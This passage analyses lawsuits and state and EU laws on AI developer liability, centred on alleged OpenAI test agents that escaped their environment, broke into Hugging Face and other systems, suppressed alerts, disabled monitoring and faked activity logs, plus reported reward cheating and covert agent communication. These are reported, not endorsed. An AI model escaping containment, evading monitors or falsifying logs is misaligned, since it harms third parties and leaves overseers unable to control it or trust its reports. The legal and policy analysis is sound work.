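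The deception claim depends on comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored, but broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a specific allegation from the complaint, that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. If true, this is useful evidence because a court could check it against OpenAI's records without having to decide how careful a developer of such new technology ought to be.

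Bonta traces the attack to an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, which is harder to prove. OpenAI's quick return to testing on July 7 is consistent with such a culture, but also with responders sincerely believing they had fixed the problem. Messages about deadlines from that week, or any record of an employee who asked for a longer pause and was overruled, would help show which explanation is right. Bonta also alleges, according to Headwaters Wire, that on September 25 OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models and that it ended the pause on October 1. Six days is short, but whether it was enough depends on what the company fixed in that time.

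### Eighty losses of control

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint mentions attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. The alleged repeated loss of control comes closest of the allegations to a pattern or practice, but the number needs context.

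OpenAI says it has searched the records of millions of agent runs. If there were four million, 80 losses of control would be one in every 50,000 runs. Escapes would be rare at that rate, but it could still be unacceptable, since one escape can harm many people. The seriousness of the 80 cases also matters, because an agent that looked up an answer on a public website is much less worrying than one that broke into a medical database.

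The dates matter most for determining what warning OpenAI had. After July, OpenAI and others identified similar attacks, partly by searching old records with better tools. An escape that happened in April but was discovered in September could not have warned anyone in July. The decision to resume testing looks reckless if staff knew about 20 of the 80 before July 7, but more like a serious mistake if they knew about two.

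Later discoveries bear instead on whether the danger continues. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The report can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but it is a reason for a court to order changes now.

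Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it responded to subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Messages to outsiders would do little to establish who advised against stopping the test on June 27, because the records that could settle that are internal.

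The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company discovered the intrusion. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert came on July 19, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials the next day, and it then contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the connection. If that version is accurate, OpenAI deserves only a little credit for its monitoring, because the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days when their attack on OpenAI itself triggered the alert.

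### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, end the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the practices he challenges. He also seeks repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

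The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, 80 violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 together. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta also alleges that the agents took about 17,600 separate actions in the attack. Counting each of those would bring the total to $88 million. For the deception claim, a court might count each person OpenAI misled, which could make the figure far larger. At the low end, the penalties would hardly matter to OpenAI, and a court order about testing would matter much more. The order could set specific rules that a judge can enforce, roughly as the Williams settlement did for Detroit's police.

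The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. Bonta has to show harm to the public, but the known victims are particular organizations. He argues that everyone with an internet-connected computer has to bear the cost of protecting it from OpenAI's experiments. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, because they had known it was dangerous. The ruling helps Bonta, but it also makes what OpenAI knew important again. OpenAI can reply that it has fixed the testing environment and that a risk of future escapes isn't yet a nuisance.

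OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said it had notified the affected organizations.

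OpenAI also says in its reports that such tests make its models safer, that it ran them in an isolated environment, and that the agents acted without human direction. It says the intrusion did not affect its customers' data. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users but does little for a company in Hugging Face's position, which faces the models as configured for testing.

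If every lab struggles to control its agents, OpenAI may be no more careless than its competitors. But a developer that knows this has more reason to stop a test when agents get out.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI brought in several outside groups, including METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk. In an update on July 29, OpenAI (2026) described their review, which it calls independent, as an assessment of the models' behavior. CrowdStrike, a security company, was to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face, and of how this had affected others. As OpenAI describes these assignments, none covered its own staff's decisions.

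OpenAI's technical report covers technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the wider review, so the people who ran the test are not reviewing themselves without supervision, though the committee is part of OpenAI.

An investigation's scope affects what it can find. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the agents' behavior: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and adopting goals from one another. All four describe the models. Even if they are correct, they don't explain why a warning from late May didn't reach the people who restarted the tests in July. The NTSB could investigate Uber's supervision of its drivers after the Tempe crash partly because it has the legal power to demand records, whereas METR and Redwood had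 to rely on what OpenAI agreed to show them.

An investigator looking for organizational fault would want the late-May team's messages, the notes behind the June 27 advice, and the name of whoever approved the July 7 restart. The investigator would also need to interview those people and find out what deadlines they faced. OpenAI's report refers to an internal team, on-call staff and leaders without explaining who reported to whom.

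Some of this evidence may never become public. OpenAI says its outside lawyers had help from experts, including CrowdStrike. Companies often arrange investigations this way because communications made to obtain legal advice are usually confidential, even in a lawsuit. The underlying facts are not protected, so Bonta could still question the on-call staff under oath, but he might not be able to see what they told the lawyers.

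### Other developers' explanations

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to an Associated Press story in SHOOTonline. The Associated Press also reported that Anthropic had recently described models that went beyond their instructions, accessed the web and got around other companies' security.

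Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an outside company it had hired. OpenAI's explanation is mostly about how its models behaved, while Meta's sounds like one person got a setting wrong. That may well have happened, but if one wrong setting is enough to let a model attack another company, the test had no second barrier, and somebody had decided to run it that way. A careful tester could have exposed a simple mistake in minutes by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before starting the model.

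Because Irregular is a contractor, Meta probably isn't vicariously liable for Irregular's carelessness, although courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. Meta could still be negligent in how it chose and supervised Irregular. Meta's best evidence would be a record of what it required Irregular to check, and of whether anyone at Meta confirmed that Irregular had done those checks.

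## Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies over harm from ChatGPT. He also sued their chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. California's later suit over the Hugging Face intrusion names only OpenAI's companies. If Florida proves that OpenAI tested and released models in an unsafe way, a court will have to decide whether Altman should also be held responsible.

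The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims, nine against both Altman and the companies. Four of the nine are under the state's consumer protection statute, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other five are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The tenth claim, for fraud, is against the companies alone and relies on their marketing, such as the statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

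Florida wants court orders, damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer statute. A violation counts as willful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so an executive who was merely careless could owe penalties.

### What Altman allegedly did

According to the complaint, Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The complaint says OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a model, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months. Safety staff allegedly asked for more time, and Altman "personally overruled them". One employee later said, "We basically failed at the process."

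If that is true, the short test was Altman's own decision, and the state doesn't have to rely on his title. But the complaint gives no source for the claim that he overruled anyone. Much of its other evidence about him comes from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* profile from April 2026. The main allegations about safety all have gaps:

| Alleged act | What the state would still need to show |
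|---|---|
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | What risks they told him about, and whether more testing would have prevented a particular harm |
| In 2023 he told OpenAI's president that, on legal advice, a new model needed no safety review. The general counsel was "confused" about where he got that idea | Whether the model skipped the review, and whether anyone was hurt as a result |
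| In December 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them | Whether he knew this, and how it harmed people in Florida |
| He promised a safety team 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and it got 1 to 2 percent | Who decided to give it less, and what a team studying the long-term control of AI would have done about chatbot conversations |

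Causation is a problem even for the GPT-4o allegation. The complaint links the model to several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about an update from late April 2025, after Raine's death and almost a year after the launch, so longer testing in May 2024 could not have caught the problem. The state's better argument is probably that longer testing might have shown how the original model responded to suicidal users over many conversations.

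The complaint also spends several pages on Altman's earlier career, including two attempts by employees of his first startup to remove him. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove what someone did on one occasion by showing that they behaved badly on others. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 because he was "not candid" with it, and he returned four days later. The firing is more relevant, because directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about safety problems.

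### Taking part or being in charge

Officers are liable for wrongs they personally take part in, even when acting for the company, but not just for holding office. At the valuation firm, a department head who orders clerks to stop checking drafts has taken part in any wrong that results. A chief executive who never heard of the order has not, although the firm may owe the full loss.

In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court applied this rule to the consumer protection statute, requiring a plaintiff to allege that the individual participated directly in the improper dealings. But under the statute, Florida courts must give great weight to federal decisions on deceptive practices, and federal courts can also hold an individual liable for having authority to control the practice. If the government wants money, it must also show that the individual knew about the practice or deliberately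 avoided knowing.

The state has pleaded both routes to liability, alleging that Altman directed the conduct and that he generally controlled it. The second is much easier to prove against a chief executive, since most have authority over nearly everything their company does. Without the requirement of knowledge, this rule would make chief executives liable simply for holding the position.

Altman may also argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him, since he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a negligence suit over security at a convenience store, the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over the chain's chief executive for decisions he made elsewhere on the company's behalf. The court made an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida left Altman out of its fraud claim, so it would probably have to rely on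 the claims about deceptive and reckless conduct to keep him in the case.

### The case in December 2026

So far, the parties have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court sent it back to state court in September. The state's consumer claims partly depend on a federal children's privacy law, but that did not give the federal court jurisdiction.

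On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion cites incidents with OpenAI's agents that were not in the June complaint, including the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of them became public after the complaint was filed. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December.

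Naming Altman adds little to the injunction. Under Florida's rules, an order against a company already binds any officer who knows about it. Naming him matters more for damages and penalties, and it would matter if he left OpenAI.

OpenAI's public reply doesn't address Altman's role. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that the company wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". In separate suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the state court agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's claims for defective design and failure to warn would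 fail against both Altman and the companies. Its claims for negligence and deception would survive because they don't require a product.

### Rats in the warehouse

A few American criminal statutes let prosecutors charge executives who took no part in a violation. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him that the company's Philadelphia warehouse was unsanitary. In late 1971 inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and in January 1972 the agency wrote to him again. When inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but some food was still contaminated by rodents.

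Park testified that after the January letter he consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice president in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. He said he didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. He also agreed that his responsibilities included sanitation, and that the same trouble in two cities showed that the company's system "wasn't working perfectly".

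The jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3. The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he meant to break the law or handled the food himself. An executive can still argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

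Park's evidence would have been a decent defense to the Philadelphia violations. A president with 874 stores has to delegate, and he could reasonably have trusted the people he chose. It was a much weaker defense to the Baltimore violations, because he already knew that the arrangement had failed once and he relied on it again. The three dissenters thought the judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park for his position alone, without finding that he was careless. The instructions were weaker on this point than the facts, which supported a finding of carelessness.

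Prosecutors use the doctrine mainly in food, drug and pollution cases, where a violation can endanger many people who cannot protect themselves. The penalties are usually light, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. The government had accepted that neither man knew the eggs were contaminated.

No federal statute treats unsafe AI testing this way, and Florida's suit is civil, so *Park* can't be used directly against Altman. But under a similar rule, if OpenAI's leaders had the authority to make staff report things like the agents' message board, they could not excuse themselves by saying they hadn't heard about it.

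### What directors owe their company

Directors have a separate duty to keep themselves informed. It comes from a Delaware case, *In re Caremark* (1996), about a healthcare company that paid roughly $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Delaware law applies because OpenAI's companies are registered there. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

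Directors are liable for either failure only if they acted in bad faith. Directors who tried to oversee the company but did it badly are not liable, so this standard is much more forgiving than ordinary negligence. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

The duty is also owed to the company, so neither Florida nor a user's family can sue for a breach of it. The board can sue on the company's behalf, but it would have to sue its own members or colleagues. A shareholder can take over the claim only by showing that the board can't judge it impartially. Any money recovered goes to the company.

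*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few cases to get past these obstacles. Three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that was contaminated with listeria. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but there was no sign in the minutes that anyone had told the board. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell had complied with regulators' required inspections, but this compliance did not show that its directors had tried to oversee safety themselves.

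In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas. The case concerned the head of human resources at McDonald's, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so the ruling could matter to someone in Altman's position. But the judge dismissed the shareholders' suit within weeks. He found that the directors had responded to the problem and could therefore decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue its former officer, so the shareholders could not sue on the company's behalf.

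### A board that received no incident reports

Suppose the valuation firm's AI drafts caused 50 costly errors last year and its board received no reports of them. Whether the directors breached their duty depends on why the board received none.

If nobody ever arranged for such reports, the case looks like Blue Bell's, because accurate figures matter about as much to a valuation firm as safe ice cream does to a creamery. The shareholders might still lose, because Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply *Caremark* to ordinary business risks, and a false rent figure that a clerk honestly missed is one. The claim would be much stronger if the firm had been telling clients that a person checked every report, because the board would then have failed to watch for possible fraud.

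If the board asked for quarterly reports and the head of operations left the errors out, the directors made an effort, and that officer is the better defendant. But if the reports showed no errors for two years while the accounts showed $2.5 million a year in payments to clients, directors who saw both had a reason to ask questions. To prove bad faith, a shareholder would still need evidence that they noticed the contradiction and chose to ignore it.

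### Naming the responsible person in advance

British financial regulators make firms decide who is in charge before something goes wrong, rather than leaving courts to work it out afterward. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, grew out of frustration that almost no senior banker had been penalized for the 2008 crisis. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

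The regime is stricter than *Caremark*, which requires bad faith, and more lenient than *Park*, under which an executive must show that compliance was nearly impossible to avoid liability. It also doesn't let executives excuse themselves by saying the job was someone else's.

Penalties have been rare. The consultancy Bovill learned through a freedom of information request that the Financial Conduct Authority opened more than 30 investigations into senior managers in the regime's first few years and penalized only one. The manager was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who paid about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He would probably have been liable under the ordinary rule too, because he made the attempt himself.

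The case of TSB was a better test of the regime. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, which left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurances without making sure that TSB properly checked whether the system was ready. The bank had already paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

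The low number of penalties may mean that managers are taking more care because they know their names are on the statements, or that regulators find it too hard to prove a manager failed to take reasonable steps. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator.

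### Should the person in charge pay?

The main argument for personal liability is that a fine on the company may hardly affect whoever made the decision. For example, an executive might get a $1 million bonus for launching a product on time, while cutting the tests short to do so creates a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, but an executive who owns 0.1 percent of the company bears only $5,000 of that, far less than the bonus. The sentencing guidelines raise a company's fine when its leaders were involved, but shareholders still pay the increase.

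The Florida penalties might be too small to matter much to OpenAI. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children under 13 in the state, the total would be $200 million. The complaint says investors value OpenAI at $850 billion, so the penalties would be about 0.02 percent of its value.

Personal fines have a similar weakness. At the same 10 percent chance, a fine would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the bonus, and few executives could pay that. American companies can also often reimburse or insure their officers. When Boeing's directors settled a *Caremark* suit over the 737 Max crashes for $237.5 million, insurers paid. British financial firms are not allowed to pay a manager's regulatory fine, which is one reason even a small fine may deter. A ban from the industry is even harder to pass on to someone else.

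One objection is that punishing an individual gives everyone else an excuse not to look for faults in the organization. If a Florida jury blamed GPT-4o's short test entirely on Altman, nobody would have to ask why OpenAI's safety process let one person cut it short. A court can avoid this by holding both the company and the executive liable, as the Australian judges did with the training college and its acting chief executive.

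Defensive paperwork is a more serious drawback. A manager who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps has good reason to collect signed assurances, and Krawiec's criticism of compliance programs applies to these too. Abarca had assurances from the supplier, but the regulator didn't accept them as a substitute for checking. If regulators consistently take that position, managers have less to gain from collecting assurances.

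Personal liability may also discourage good people from taking safety jobs. Security chiefs raised this worry after the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023 over statements about the company's cybersecurity. A judge threw out most of the case the next year, and the agency later dropped the rest. There is little good evidence on how many people turned down such jobs because of the suit, but the risk is plausible, especially when the job carries responsibility without the power to delay a release.

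The GPT-4o allegations show why that power matters. Florida alleges that OpenAI's safety staff asked for more time and didn't get it. A rule assigning responsibility for the tests would therefore need to make whoever could refuse that request answerable, rather than the head of safety.

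## What frontier AI laws require of a developer's processes

Courts usually examine a company's safety process only after something has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publicly describe their process beforehand and then follow it. The three texts, which share much of their wording, are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

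All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

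| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
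| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of such incidents | None in the act | For staff who handle the risk of such incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

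In all three states, a developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, so a company in Hugging Face's position has no claim of its own. New York's act also says that a large developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

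The rule against breaking one's own framework is useful because an attorney general can enforce it without proving what a careful developer would have done. If OpenAI never set up the monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, as California's suit alleges, it might have violated SB 53 as well as the older laws behind that suit. But the rule also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a commitment to review every alert within an hour is much easier to break than a commitment to "appropriate monitoring". New York's requirement for detail should reduce that incentive a little. A developer that weakens its framework also has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

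### What regulators would learn before anyone is hurt

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check what they say. So far, frontier AI laws rely more on that trust than on government checks.

The framework describes the process a developer is supposed to follow. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. These summaries would show whether the developer had done the tests promised in its framework, but it doesn't have to publish them for a model it never releases. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

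For internal models, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A California developer can choose the alternative schedule itself, but a New York developer needs the regulator's agreement. The summaries are confidential and cover only what the developer thought to assess. OpenAI's responders treated the June and July break-ins mainly as software faults, so a summary written at the time might not have mentioned them.

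Whistleblower protection could bring almost any problem to light, provided that somebody reports it. California and Illinois both require large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Such a channel could have got the late-May warning to OpenAI's officers and directors despite whatever stopped it, although a quarterly report might have arrived after the July intrusion. Directors who receive these reports would also find it hard to argue later that nobody had told them.

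However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who ran the shared software service and noticed agents leaving messages there might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous test may be legal.

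The Illinois audit is the best of these tools for examining a process. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must see unredacted documents, list any material departures from the law's requirements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. An auditor could therefore ask how a warning gets from the team that sees it to whoever can stop a test. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

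But the audit measures compliance, and a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety the framework must achieve.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion wasn't reportable

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which under all three laws means one of four things:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
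2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described the threshold as death or injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Her description overstates the threshold for loss of control, where one injury is enough. But nobody is known to have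 been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so Snow's statement holds for the first three definitions.

It is less convincing for the fourth, which covers deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring and requires no injury or damage. The California Assembly committee's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits deception from its summary of what developers must report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a later finding by METR that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like this kind of deception. The exception for evaluations doesn't clearly apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

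The remaining question is whether the agents' conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can spend days inside another company's systems unnoticed might do the same at a hospital or a power company. But these agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face's analysis found that most skilled hackers could use the same techniques. METR published its finding after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. Even so, the office told Mission Local in September that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

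Legislators narrowed the definition deliberately. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill included limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits.

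### What would have to change

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. It proposes requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover the break-in at Hugging Face without proof of injury or a large loss.

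The law's reporting requirement would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on July 20. Even a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. To warn anyone in time, the law would have to cover the earlier escapes, when agents had got past OpenAI's own controls but had not yet attacked another company.

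The length of the deadline can then determine whether a report arrives before an intrusion. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced the takeover of an internal service to the test. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, ten days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as July 12, in the middle of the intrusion. Under either deadline, a report on the forbidden internet access that one team saw in late May would have been due before the intrusion.

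A report wouldn't have stopped the test by itself, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to do that. It might still have helped, because somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what happened and decide whether it was serious. If the company had then carried on, the report would also have been good evidence that it had notice.

Requiring developers to report every loss of control, however trivial, would generate many reports. OpenAI alone reportedly admitted to more than 80 cases. A workable rule might cover any case where a model gets past a barrier meant to isolate it, with a short form for cases where the model reached nothing sensitive. Airlines and their regulators have long collected similar reports of near misses.

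Changing the definition of an incident would still leave out weaker models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in the company's recent incidents was not a frontier model. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to report incidents involving such models. California's technology department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but this review doesn't cover the definition of an incident. New York's regulator can consider adding reporting requirements by rule, so it may be able to act without a new law.

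### Who is responsible inside the company

The state laws require a developer to describe its internal governance but leave the arrangement largely up to the developer. The European Union has gone further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Signing is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, for the most capable models, divides responsibility into four parts:

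- Oversight belongs to the board or a similar body, for example through a risk committee.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It can belong to the executives who run research or products, who then assign parts of it to managers below them.
- Support and monitoring can belong to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development.
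- Assurance means checking whether the process is adequate and telling the board. Internal or external auditors can do this.

This arrangement addresses the problem Florida alleges in the case of GPT-4o, that safety staff asked for more time and someone else could refuse. The code allows the executive who wants to launch a model to also own the risk of launching it. At OpenAI in July 2026, an investigator could have started with whoever owned the risk from internal tests and asked why the late-May warning hadn't reached that person.

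Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code suggests some signs of a healthy culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. These come closer to measuring outcomes than a count of completed training courses would. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with no minimum death toll or financial loss, so the intrusion would have fitted this rule better than SB 53's.

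### Fining a company without finding a culprit

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice.

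For most other violations of the Act, national authorities set fines using a longer list of factors. They consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent, how responsible the company was given its technical and organizational measures, whether it reported the problem itself, and what it did to limit the harm. A US judge considers much the same factors when calculating a culpability score, but the AI Act doesn't assign them points.

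The EU's Court of Justice considered whose negligence counts in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case. Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, kept tenants' personal data in an archive with no way to delete data the company no longer needed. The Berlin data protection authority told it to fix this in 2017, found in 2019 that it still hadn't, and fined it more than €14 million. A Berlin court threw out the fine because German law required the authority to identify a particular manager or representative who had committed the violation.

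The Court of Justice held that member states could not impose that requirement. A company is responsible for violations by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if its managers did not take part or know. The authority must still show fault. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realized this.

This is nearly the reverse of the *Tesco* decision, in which the company avoided liability because the person at fault was only a shop manager. It also fits a case like Deutsche Wohnen's, where no one employee may have done anything remarkable. Somebody chose the archive, others used it, and nobody replaced it for about two years after the warning. The AI Act uses the same words, "intentionally or negligently", so courts will probably read it the same way. The Commission would then need to establish only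 whether OpenAI as a whole could have been unaware that it was breaking the Act, not which employee should have passed on a warning.

### Defective products and failure to prevent fraud

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective products regardless of fault. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

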